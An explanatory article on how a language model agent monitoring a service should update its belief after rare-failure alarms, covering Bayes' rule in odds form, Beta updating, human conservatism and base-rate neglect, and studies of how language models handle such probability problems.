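# Do language model agents update correctly on evidence of rare failures?

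## What should one report of a rare failure do to a belief?

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a software tool, reads the result, and uses it to choose its next action. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* defines agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Willison (2025), who had once collected 211 definitions from other people, settled on much the same wording in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, but added that the loop serves a goal and so has a stopping point.

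A language model agent may have to monitor another system and decide when something has gone wrong. It receives alarms, log lines and reports from its tools, nearly all of which are harmless. Each is still evidence and should change the agent's estimate of the probability of a failure. The agent can update too much and treat every alarm as a failure, or update too little and carry on as normal during a real one. When the relevant rates are known, probability theory determines how large the update should be.

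Suppose an agent watches a payment service in five-minute windows, and faults occur in 1 of every 1,000 windows, or about two a week. A detector checks each window and raises an alarm in 99% of windows with a fault (its sensitivity) and 1% of windows without one (its false-positive rate). If an alarm goes off, how likely is it that there is a fault?

After an alarm, the agent should put the probability of a fault at about 9%, not 99%. A week has 2,016 windows. Two of them contain faults, and the detector almost certainly catches both. It also goes off in 1% of the 2,014 normal windows, which makes about 20 false alarms. So the agent sees about 22 alarms a week, of which two are real.

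### Bayes' rule in odds form

The general rule behind this count takes a few lines to derive. Write F for a fault in the window, N for no fault and A for an alarm, and P(A|F) for the probability of an alarm given a fault. The probability that a window has both a fault and an alarm is P(A|F) × P(F). It is also P(F|A) × P(A), since the order in which one considers the two events makes no difference. Hence

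P(F|A) × P(A) = P(A|F) × P(F)

and, by the same argument for windows without a fault,

P(N|A) × P(A) = P(A|N) × P(N).

Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of P(A), the overall frequency of alarms:

P(F|A) / P(N|A) = [P(A|F) / P(A|N)] × [P(F) / P(N)].

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, in which the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds (Benjamin 2018, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*). An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). The prior, or base rate, is the probability of a fault before the alarm, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is with a fault than without one, here 99% divided by 1%, or 99. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 99 to 999, a probability of 9.0%.

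Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The alarm scene starts at log-odds of −6.9, the alarm adds 4.6, and the result is −2.3. Zero on this scale is an even chance, so a very strong piece of evidence has moved the belief two thirds of the way to fifty-fifty. The size of the step does not depend on the starting point, which makes log-odds a convenient scale for asking whether somebody has moved too far or not far enough. (People mostly give both the evidence and the base rate less than their full weight, as Benjamin's review of the experiments found.)

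A detector's silence is also evidence. Silence is 99 times less likely when there is a fault than when there isn't, so it lowers the log-odds of a fault by 4.6 and leaves about a 1 in 99,000 chance that the window contains one.

The same arithmetic applies in medicine, with less extreme numbers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a breast-screening example in which 1% of the women have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. The likelihood ratio is only 8, and about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. The base rate is ten times that of the payment service, but the weaker test offsets this.

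Suppose a second alarm arrives for the same window, from a separate detector with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. The second alarm multiplies the odds by 99 again, making them 9,801 to 999, a probability of about 91%.

If the second alarm is a copy of the first, because one tool forwards what another has reported, the probability of a fault is still 9%. The copy follows the first alarm whether or not there is a fault, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Real monitoring tools tend to fall between independence and exact copying. For instance, two detectors may read the same faulty sensor. If the second repeats the first one's false alarms half the time, its likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.5, or about 2, and the probability rises from 9% to 16%. An agent that counts alarms without checking where they came from will badly overestimate the probability, and the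 text of the second alarm may not show that it depends on the first.

### How often the service fails, and whether it has changed

The 9% figure is the probability that this alarm is real, given a known fault rate of 1 in 1,000. When the agent has to learn the rate from experience, a failure is also evidence about how often the service fails in general, and the right update to that belief looks quite different.

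The standard tool is the Beta distribution, which spreads belief over all possible failure rates between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, a and b, act like counts of failures and successes seen before the record begins, and its mean, a/(a + b), is the estimated failure rate. Littlewood and Wright (1997) use it in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* for tests of a reactor's shutdown software. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the system then fails r times in n independent trials, the update adds the r failures to a and the n − r successes to b. The posterior is therefore Beta(a + r, b + n − r), and the estimated rate becomes (a + r)/(a + b + n).

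When a first failure follows a long clean record, the numerator goes from a to a + 1 while the denominator hardly changes, so the estimated rate rises by a factor of about (a + 1)/a. The estimate doubles if a = 1 and rises elevenfold if a = 0.1. The length of the clean record barely affects this factor, though it does determine the estimate before the failure.

So a doubling and an elevenfold jump can both be correct, depending on what the observer believed at the outset. The prior with a = 1 and b = 1 treats every failure rate as equally likely. Changing a to 0.1 puts half of the belief on rates below 1 in 1,000 and spreads the rest over rates that run much higher. An observer with this second prior thinks the service is probably very reliable but might be quite bad, so a failure is strong evidence for the bad case. After 1,000 clean windows, the two priors give estimates of about 1 in 1,000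 and 1 in 10,000. One failure then raises the estimates to about 1 in 500 and 1 in 900, which shrinks the disagreement from tenfold to less than twofold.

One more failure should change an estimate very little if the estimate already rests on many failures. If the figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from 50 faults in 50,000 windows, then a is about 50 and another fault raises the estimate by 2%. An unconfirmed alarm should also count for less than a confirmed fault. With a = 1, b = 999 and the detector described above, a confirmed fault would double the estimated rate, but an unconfirmed alarm raises it by only about 9%, because the alarm has a 9% chance of being a real fault.

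The rule of three is a simpler guide when no failure has occurred yet. If n trials pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because a system with failure rate p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. For the payment service, a thousand windows without a failure, or about three and a half days, give a bound of 0.3%. That is three times the true rate, and a service with the true rate would have such a run more than a third of the time.

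*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewers of medical treatments, gives the rule with a warning that zero detected events do not mean zero risk, and that reviewers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The same caution applies to an agent reading logs. The 3/n figure is also an upper bound, not an estimate of the failure rate. Drug-safety practice uses it to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this makes some of them look more common than they are. Similarly, thirty windows with no detected failure are compatible with a failure rate of 10%, but they don't give an agent reason to expect a rate that high.

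At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In Littlewood and Wright's reactor example, the utility wanted to show with that confidence that the shutdown software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Starting from the prior that treats all rates alike, this requires 4,602 consecutive demands without a failure. If the software fails on demand 1,000, engineers must find and remove the fault, and the repaired version must then be tested. One proposal was to repeat the original test as if the software were new, on the grounds that this gives no credit for the earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright show that this is less cautious than it sounds, because it also ignores the failure. When the failure is counted, the repaired software needs 5,635 further demands without a failure. That number would be 6,634 if the failure came on the first demand and 2,033 if it came on the last demand of the original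 test.

They then argue that the target was a poor choice, because an operator cares about getting through the next stretch of use without a failure, not about a bound on the failure rate. If the target is instead the chance of getting through that stretch, set so that the first test is as long as before, every failure makes the next test longer, even a failure on the last demand. So how much one failure should count depends on what the observer is trying to predict.

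Littlewood and Wright's formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant. They admit this is not cautious enough, because a botched repair could make the software worse by an amount nobody can bound, and their model does not account for that. An agent monitoring a live service has the same problem every time engineers release new code. A failure may mean that the old estimate of the failure rate was too low, or that the estimate was right for the old code and the new code fails more often.

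Odds can also account for a possible change in the service. Suppose a bad release would raise the fault rate from 1 in 1,000 windows to 1 in 10, and the agent initially puts the chance that the latest release is bad at 1 in 200. A confirmed fault is 100 times more probable under a bad release, so it raises that chance from 0.5% to 33%. An alarm alone is only about ten times more probable, because false alarms occur whether or not the release is bad, so it raises the chance to just under 5%. But if the release is bad, the alarm is 92% likely to be real instead of 9%. Averaging over the two cases, an agent that allows for a bad release should put the probability of a fault after an alarm at 13%, rather than 9%.

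### Calibration, coherence and the size of an update

The usual ways of grading probability judgements can miss a wrong update. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a 10% probability happen one time in ten. One window in a thousand contains a fault, so a monitor that gives every window a 0.1% probability of a fault is perfectly calibrated, even though its estimate never changes when there is an alarm.

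Calibrated probabilities need not be coherent either. Probabilities are coherent if they agree with each other under the rules of probability, whether or not they fit the world. Suppose the same monitor, when asked whether a window is free of faults, does take the detector into account and answers 91% after an alarm and 99.999% after silence. Those answers are calibrated too. But after an alarm, its probabilities for "fault" (0.1%) and "no fault" (91%) add up to 91.1% instead of 100%.

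A second monitor could be coherent and still wrong. It starts from the correct base rate but uses a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. After an alarm, it therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by 990 instead of 99 and puts the probability of a fault at about 50%. That estimate follows from its assumptions, but faults occur in only 9% of those windows.

A monitor can also update by the right amount when its probabilities are uncalibrated and inconsistent with each other. Suppose a third monitor starts from a base rate of 10%, which is a hundred times too high. When the alarm sounds, it correctly multiplies its odds of a fault by 99, which raises its probability to 92%. When asked separately for the probability of no fault, it gives 20%, so its two answers add up to 112%.

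A tester needs to know the model's probability before the alarm as well as after it, because the final answer alone does not show which mistake the model made. An answer of 50% after the alarm could come from the right base rate and a tenfold exaggeration of the evidence, or from a base rate of 1% and a correct reading of the evidence. In the first case the monitor needs better information about the detector, and in the second it needs better information about the service.

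### Three ways to read a model's belief

All this assumes that we can tell what a model believes. Researchers usually ask the model for a number, look at the probabilities it assigns to words, or watch what it does, and these methods do not always give the same result. The correct answer, which is 9% in the alarm scene, does not depend on any of them. The notation guide in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls it the reference posterior, the probability that follows from a declared prior, likelihood and model of the evidence.

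Asking the model for a probability is the easiest method. It works with any model, and the answer converts directly to log odds. But the stated probability may be unrelated to how the model then acts.

The second method uses the probability that a language model assigns, at each step, to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A researcher can ask the model whether there is a fault and read off the probability of "yes". *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared choice probabilities recovered in this way with those the model stated outright, and the two methods produced clearly different demand curves. A token probability also measures how likely the model is to give an answer, which is not always how likely it judges the fault to be. A model that has correctly put the probability of a fault at 9% and has to answer yes or no should answer "no" every time, so its probability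 for "yes" would be near zero.

For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the token probability also depends on when it is measured. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had one such model, gpt-oss-20b, find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a move. The move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 early in the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. A study that uses this method therefore has to fix the point at which it measures the probability.

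An agent's actions matter most in the end, but we can infer its belief from an action only if we know how bad it considers each kind of mistake. At a 9% chance of a fault, it makes sense to wake an engineer only if a missed fault is more than about ten times as bad as a needless call. An agent that ignores the alarm may have underestimated the danger, or it may have judged the danger correctly and considered a needless call very bad. Sometimes an agent also fails to act on what it believes. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. They chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common the failure is.

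Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' stated beliefs with their actions without needing to know how bad each kind of error would be. They gave models medical cases, asked for the probability of a diagnosis, and asked for a decision on the same case in a separate conversation. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient, also knowing the decision should not help someone predict the true diagnosis. It did help, so the models had information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

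Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected 16 different answers per case for 500 cases in each of three fields: kidney-disease screening, the bluffing game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, with the stakes expressed as a probability threshold, as how much worse one error was than the other, or as a bet. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case and checked how well it predicted answers they had held back. For the best models, one stated probability did over 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the other answers together. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet.

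Smolin and Wilder tested single decisions, not long monitoring tasks with tools, and leave other kinds of task to future work. Still, their results make a strong model's stated probability a reasonable first measure of its belief. If a weak model ignores an alarm, a tester should reword the choice and test again before concluding that the model's belief is the cause.

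## How do people misjudge such evidence, and how is it measured?

Psychologists have compared people's updates with Bayes' rule since the early 1960s, using problems simple enough to have a known correct answer. People often update too little on new evidence, which psychologists call conservatism. But they also tend to give too little weight to the base rate, which makes them update too much when the evidence points to something rare.

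### Conservatism: chips drawn from a bag

The standard experiment uses two bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

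Most people say 70% or 80%, according to the psychologist Ward Edwards, who started this line of research. The correct answer is 97%. A red chip is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as probable if the bag is mostly red than if it is mostly blue. A blue chip counts just as strongly the other way, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. Starting from even odds, the other four red chips each multiply the odds by 2.33, giving about 30 to 1. In log-odds, the belief should rise by 3.4, but for somebody who answers 75% it has risen by 1.1, about a third as much.

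Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments and found that this conservatism was weaker when each chip was weaker evidence, while the starting probabilities made no difference. People came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale. Percentages stop at 100, and people may hesitate to go near the end of the scale. This is only part of the explanation, because Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, a report for the US Air Force, found plenty of conservatism in people who answered in odds.

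One early task was much like monitoring. In *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966) showed people dots described as the output of a computerized radar system. Each dot fell in one of twelve sectors, and the process generating the dots could be in any of four states. Participants were shown the prior probability of each state and the chance of a dot in each sector under each state. After every dot, they estimated the probability of each state. Edwards' Air Force report describes a task of the same design, in which no participant came close to being as certain as the data justified.

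Edwards thought people judged individual observations accurately but combined them badly. He therefore proposed that, in military command systems, experts should judge how probable each report was under each hypothesis and a machine should multiply the probabilities.

Later evidence only partly supports that diagnosis. If combining were the whole problem, people would update correctly on a single chip, but on average they still move too little. In 1968, Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards tested another explanation, that people misjudge how likely each sample is. They asked 24 students how often each possible sample would come out of each bag, and the students' answers were too evenly spread, especially for larger samples. The students' conservative conclusions were close to what Bayes' rule gives when applied to those mistaken estimates.

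People also tend to judge a sample by its proportions and pay too little attention to its size. Kahneman and Tversky used decks with a given mark on either two thirds or one third of the cards. They told different groups that 4 of 6, 8 of 12 or 40 of 60 cards drawn had the mark, and asked how likely it was that the cards came from the deck with more marks. The correct answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. Benjamin notes that most other experiments found some sensitivity to sample size, but much less than Bayes' rule requires.

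Feedback can make people's answers more accurate without teaching them to weigh evidence better. Donnell and DuCharme told people the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and their conservatism disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But they had only learned to give more extreme answers. When the experimenters gave them a new kind of problem, one that untrained people tend to get right, their answers were too extreme.

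### Base-rate neglect: cabs, mammograms and engineers

In the best-known base-rate problem, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night. Of the city's cabs, 85% are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness who identified each colour correctly 80% of the time in tests says the cab was Green. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

The witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, and the prior odds are 15 to 85. The posterior odds are therefore 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high-school graduates, about 10% came close to this figure. The most common answer, given by 36%, was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy. That answer would be correct if the city had equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs.

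Doctors have made the same mistake with mammograms. David Eddy reported in 1982 that most of the physicians he asked put the probability of cancer after a positive result at about 75%. His figures were close to those in the breast-screening example above, so the correct answer was about 8%.

Kahneman and Tversky found a way to detect base-rate neglect without knowing how strong the evidence was. They gave people a short description of a man called Jack, who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and asked for the probability that he was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the description came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other was told 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The odds in the two groups should differ by a factor of 5.4 (70/30 divided by 30/70), however strongly the description points to an engineer. Averaged over Jack and four similar descriptions,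 the first group answered 50% and the second 55%, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. The same comparison would work for a log line with an unknown likelihood ratio.

When Kahneman and Tversky gave no description, people answered with the base rate. When the description fitted engineers and lawyers equally well, the median answer was 50% in both groups. This result is less secure than the one with Jack, because several later experimenters did not find base-rate neglect with uninformative descriptions. But Troutman and Shanteau found a small effect of the same kind with coloured beads. After two beads had raised people's average probability for one box to 69.9%, the experimenters drew a "sample" of no beads and asked again. The average fell to 66.9%, so merely being asked to update seems to weaken what people already believe.

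Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case. The mix of cabs in a city seems to have little to do with a particular accident, while the witness saw the cab itself. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to say that 85% of the city's cab *accidents* involved Blue cabs, far fewer people ignored the base rate. Bar-Hillel also largely eliminated the neglect by making the evidence less specific, so that the witness heard an intercom instead of seeing the cab, and 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones had intercoms. If Bar-Hillel is right, a failure rate for web services in general will be easier to ignore than a rate for the service on the screen.

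### One equation with two weights

Conservatism and base-rate neglect can exist together because they concern different quantities. The economist David Grether introduced the standard way to separate them in 1980, with a regression that gives each quantity its own weight:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds.

Under Bayes' rule, c and d are both 1. A person underweights the evidence if c is below 1, and the base rate if d is below 1. In the bag problem the prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero, d has no effect on the answer, and only conservatism can show up. In the cab problem, the common answer of 80% corresponds to c = 1 and d = 0.

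Benjamin pooled the results of 16 papers in which people saw all the evidence at once. For experiments in which people saw the evidence piece by piece and updated after each piece, he averaged the published estimates from seven papers.

| How people saw the evidence | Weight on evidence (c) | Weight on base rate (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All at once, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
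| Piece by piece | 0.53 | 0.88 |

All six averages are below 1, and paying people did not remove either error. But c and d describe behaviour in particular problems and are not fixed human traits. When people saw a single chip, the average c was 0.70, or 0.86 if they were paid, and it was generally lower for larger samples. People also differed from one another. In several piece-by-piece experiments, a third to a half of participants did not change their answer after a new signal. One researcher concluded that these people accounted for the whole shortfall, while others still found conservatism after leaving them out.

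The equation implies a problem with testing a monitor on one question. In the payment service example, faults occur in 1 of every 1,000 windows, and the detector's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 99. Suppose an observer has c = 1/2 and d = 2/3, which are plausible values for a person.

| What the observer learns about one window | Correct probability of a fault | Observer's answer |
|---|---|---|
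| One alarm | 9% | 9% |
| Two independent alarms, judged together | 91% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms, judged one after the other | 91% | 68% |
| The detector stays silent | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| A log line equally likely with or without a fault | 0.1% | 1% |

After one alarm, the observer's estimate is exactly right, but only by accident. The prior log-odds are −6.9, and the observer uses two thirds of that, −4.6. The alarm should add 4.6, but the observer adds only half, 2.3. The two errors cancel, leaving log-odds of −2.3, or a probability of 9%. A second alarm adds another 2.3, which raises the estimate only to 50%.

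The other rows also matter for monitoring. After silence, the observer's estimate is still about 1 in 1,000, so the reassuring result seems to have had no effect. A log line that carries no information raises the estimate tenfold, because the act of updating has weakened the base rate and nothing has replaced it. (This last figure assumes that uninformative evidence triggers base-rate neglect, which experiments have not consistently found.)

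A tester can recover the weights by asking about one alarm and then about two. The answers of 9% and 50% differ by 2.3 in log-odds, while a second alarm should add 4.6, so c is 1/2. The first answer then gives d = 2/3. This works only if the observer considers both alarms together and weighs them equally. An observer who updates after each alarm starts the second update from 9% and multiplies its log-odds by 2/3. This discounts the base rate a second time, which is why the table gives 68% for that case. For a correct updater, the grouping makes no difference. When Benjamin wrote his review, only two papers had directly tested how people group signals, and in both, people's answers depended on whether the signals came together or in batches.

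Base-rate neglect can even make people less confident in a hypothesis after they see evidence that supports it. In an experiment by Griffin and Tversky, people knew that one hypothesis had a 90% prior probability. They then saw ten signals, each of which had a 60% chance of matching that hypothesis if it was true and a 40% chance if it was false. Six matching signals out of ten should have raised the probability to 95%, but the median answer was 70%.

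Whether people update too much or too little depends on the situation. Benjamin concludes that they mostly update too little, but one of his exceptions is when the prior is extreme and the signal points the other way, as with an alarm about a rare failure.

### Weak evidence counts for too much

Most of the experiments behind those averages used fairly strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) point out in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that in 21 earlier papers on simple problems with two possible answers, every signal was right at least 60% of the time. A monitor, by contrast, reads many log lines that are only slightly more likely during a fault than at other times.

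In one experiment, 500 people solved problems with even prior odds and one signal, with 16 different signal strengths across the problems. When the signal was right at least two thirds of the time, people changed their estimates too little, as in the older experiments. When it was right less than 60% of the time, they changed their estimates too much, and they treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The switch between the two errors came at 64%. Edwards had noticed something similar in his Air Force report, where people's estimates became too extreme only when each piece of evidence was very ambiguous.

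Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people perceive the strength of a signal imprecisely and are drawn towards a middling value. If strength is measured as the log likelihood ratio, their fitted curve is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76.

The payment service's alarm has a true strength of 4.6, and the curve gives it a perceived strength of 2.8, so c is about 0.6. A log line that is 5% more likely during a fault has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, and the curve makes its perceived strength nearly twice its true strength. Fifty such lines, if they are independent, should multiply the odds of a fault by about 11. Somebody who reads them one at a time and misjudges each one this way would multiply the odds by 84, almost as much as a real alarm should. The figure of 84 is probably too high for people, because they also give too little weight to the *number*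 of signals, as Augenblick and colleagues found in another part of the experiment.

They looked for the same pattern in markets, where the stakes are higher but nobody knows the correct probabilities. If people update correctly, their beliefs should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. They tested this on more than 5 million sports bets and 4 million daily prices of stock-index options. The probabilities implied by prices moved too much long before an event was decided, when news was usually weak evidence about the outcome, and tended to move too little close to the end. Option prices also reflect attitudes to risk, so the experiment is cleaner evidence, but the market results make it less likely that the pattern occurs only in the laboratory.

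### Neglecting the system behind the signal

In all these problems, the bag or the box stays the same while the evidence comes in, but a monitored service can break halfway through. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied this case with two urns, one mostly red and one mostly blue. Every sequence began with the red urn. Before each draw, the computer might switch to the blue urn, and it never switched back. Forty people saw sequences of ten balls and, after each ball, gave the probability that the computer had switched.

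Participants knew the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%. They also knew how different the urns were. Drawing a blue ball was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely from the blue urn as from the red one. Massey and Wu predicted that people would react mainly to the balls and adjust too little for these two facts, a tendency they call system neglect. If so, people should react in much the same way in every condition, which would be relatively too much where switches are rare and the balls are weak evidence, and too little where switches are common and the balls are strong evidence.

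Massey and Wu took each person's previous answer as the prior and calculated how far it should move on the next ball, to separate the latest update from earlier mistakes. With frequent switches and strong evidence, a blue ball should have raised the median probability by 23 percentage points but raised it by 12. With rare switches and weak evidence, it should have raised it by 6 points but raised it by 2. People responded to the system, but they fell short by the most percentage points where the correct step was largest.

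The prediction is about relative reactions, so it can hold even if no one overreacts. By this measure, people underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, including the most stable and noisy one. In a model fitted to the whole sequences, people erred in both directions. They treated a 2% chance of a switch as if it were about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as if it were 10%. They also overweighted a ball with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and underweighted one with a ratio of 9.

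A later brain-imaging experiment repeated the task with 30 people and did find overreaction in stable systems with noisy signals. Participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7% and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%, so they treated a tenfold difference between systems as less than twofold.

This resembles monitoring, where failures are rare and many signals are noisy. The payment service rarely fails, which should encourage overreaction to its alarm. But the detector's likelihood ratio is 99, far higher than any in these experiments, and people underweight strong evidence. System neglect therefore doesn't clearly predict whether people would overreact or underreact to that alarm. It does predict that they would overreact to a weak sign of trouble on the same service, such as one slow response.

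### Rare events that people read about or live through

Everyone in these experiments was told the relevant rates. People who learn a rate by watching behave differently, at least when choosing between options, and researchers call this difference the description-experience gap. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev showed it in 2004 by offering people choices between gambles. Some participants read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities, while others pressed buttons to sample outcomes until they felt ready to choose. The first group chose as if rare outcomes had more weight than their probability warranted, and the second as if they had less.

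Small samples explain much of this misjudgment. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 windows, an operator who has watched 500 windows has a 61% chance of having seen no faults. Operators who have seen one will have recorded a rate of at least 1 in 500, twice the true figure. The records are right on average, but the typical operator underestimates the risk. Memory can add to this, because people tend to give recent outcomes more weight, and the most recent outcomes of a rarely failing system are nearly always normal.

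Descriptions have the opposite effect. A description mentions the rare outcome however unlikely it is, and people tend to overweight small stated probabilities when they choose. Base-rate neglect has the same effect for rare events, although it means giving a stated rate too little weight, because someone who underweights a base rate of 1 in 1,000 treats the fault as more likely than it is.

The gap has mainly been found in people's choices, so it does not prove that their beliefs are wrong in the same way. A person can know roughly how often something fails and still act as though it never will. The gap does suggest that monitors told a failure rate should be tested separately from monitors shown a long clean log, even when both imply the same rate.

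### How general are the errors?

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that many base-rate errors come from the way experimenters present the numbers. People learn about the world by counting cases, and percentages hide the counts. The breast-screening example can be restated in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, the same 7% as before. The counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it.

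This format does help, but Barbey and Sloman, who reviewed the experiments in 2007, concluded that it reduces base-rate neglect without eliminating it. Only 24% of people solve such problems in this format, which Weber, Binder and Krauss attribute to a "frequency phobia" in a chapter of *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019). The dispute also matters outside the laboratory, because a monitoring tool can report "2 of the last 22 alarms were real" just as easily as a false-positive rate.

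Jonathan Koehler raised a broader objection in a 1996 literature review. He found that people usually give base rates some weight, though less than Bayes' rule prescribes. He also doubted that textbook problems are a good guide to real decisions, where base rates are often ambiguous or unreliable. Someone who suspects that a quoted rate comes from a different population has good reason to give it less weight. Benjamin's pooled estimate of d = 0.60 fits Koehler's reading of the evidence, since it indicates partial neglect.

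Measurement is also a problem, because most experimenters assume that people adopt the base rate they are given and blame any discrepancy on faulty updating. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, asked people for their priors instead. People drew a histogram of how likely they thought each proportion of red chips in a bag was, saw five chips, and drew another histogram. Ignoring the prior changes the shape of the second histogram or the position of its peak, while underweighting the evidence makes the peak too low. Because a full histogram carries more information than a single number, the researchers could estimate both errors in the same person.

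In the first experiment, about half of the 107 people who drew both histograms almost completely ignored the prior they had just drawn, and about half were conservative. In another experiment, 44% of participants who had to supply their own prior ignored it, compared with 26% of those who were given a similar one. This is evidence against the idea that people neglect base rates mainly because they distrust the experimenter's figures.

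Howe and colleagues found no systematic link between the two errors. In the first experiment, the correlation between a person's weight on the prior and weight on the evidence was 0.04 after five chips, and it stayed weak in the other experiments. With a little over 100 people per condition, the experiments could have missed a weak link. But the results are hard to reconcile with a strong link, in which people who neglect the base rate also overweight the evidence. A person's c therefore gives little indication of their d, and a tester has no reason to assume that language models are different.

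## Do models get the posterior right when the numbers are given?

When a prompt states the prior and the likelihoods, only one posterior is correct. Current language models usually find it if they can write out their reasoning first. If they have to answer at once, they often identify the right hypothesis but give it the wrong probability. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from problems with priors well above the payment service's 1 in 1,000.

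### Famous problems

Talboy and Fuller (*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, 2023) gave the mammography problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023. ChatGPT-3.5 applied Bayes' rule and got the right answer, while Bard repeated the base rate. When they asked again in August, Bard used Bayes' rule and got the right answer, but ChatGPT-3.5 got it wrong. GPT-4, added in August, was also right. They report one answer per model in each round, so the changes between rounds could be due to chance.

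They also removed the numbers from the problem and still asked for a numerical answer. Bard answered 80%, which is the test's sensitivity in the usual version of the problem. The figure may have come from its training data, where the problem and its solution appear many times.

For this reason, a correct answer to a famous problem is weak evidence that a model can calculate posteriors in general. *ChatGPT and post-test probability* (2023) notes that language models do best on problems they have often seen in training, and it tested ChatGPT on a less familiar case, with a symptom as well as a test result. It concluded that ChatGPT might not solve such cases reliably, and proposed that the model should only translate the question into probabilities and leave the calculation to a separate program.

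A correct answer can also come from a bad argument. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases, or Phobias in Bayesian Reasoning?* (2025) describes a puzzle about a hidden card, in which the prompt suggested counting cases instead of using percentages. Gemini reached the right conclusion through a wrong argument. ChatGPT solved the puzzle twice, once with Bayes' rule and once by counting 1,000 cases.

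Less famous numbers can expose the error. *DIAG* (2026), which presents a method for training a smaller "student" model in mathematics, includes a problem about two machines. Machine A makes 60% of the items and has a defect rate of 5%, while machine B makes 40% and has a defect rate of 3%. Asked for the probability that a defective item came from A, the student answered 5/8, which compares the defect rates and ignores how much each machine makes. The correct answer is 5/7. The student then checked that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to 1, but the two answers from this shortcut always do. The error is small here only because the machines make similar amounts. If machine A made 1% of the items, the shortcut would still give 62.5%, but the correct answer would be 1.7%.

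### Calculating or judging by resemblance

Whether a model uses the base rate can depend on how the question is worded. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, first gave 15 models problems that contained every number needed, and the best models did well. They then repeated Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, replacing the engineers and lawyers with professors of computer science and the humanities. The prompt gave the share of computer scientists as 75% or 25% and described one professor, Jason. The odds that Jason is a computer scientist should be 9 times as high in the 75% condition as in the 25% condition.

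When the description fitted neither group in particular, four of the six models gave answers that differed by about that factor. When it sounded like a typical computer scientist, the factor fell to between 1.2 and 2.6. These factors correspond to a prior weight d of between 0.08 and 0.43, when it should be 1. People in similar experiments averaged about 0.4, so most of these models neglected the base rate more than people do.

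Changing one word in the prompt undid this. When told to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, the models worked through Bayes' rule step by step. They could apply the rule, but did so only when the question looked like a calculation. Li and Rui suspect that models learn the calculation from worked probability exercises, and learn to judge by resemblance from training that rewards picking out distinguishing features. They did not test this explanation.

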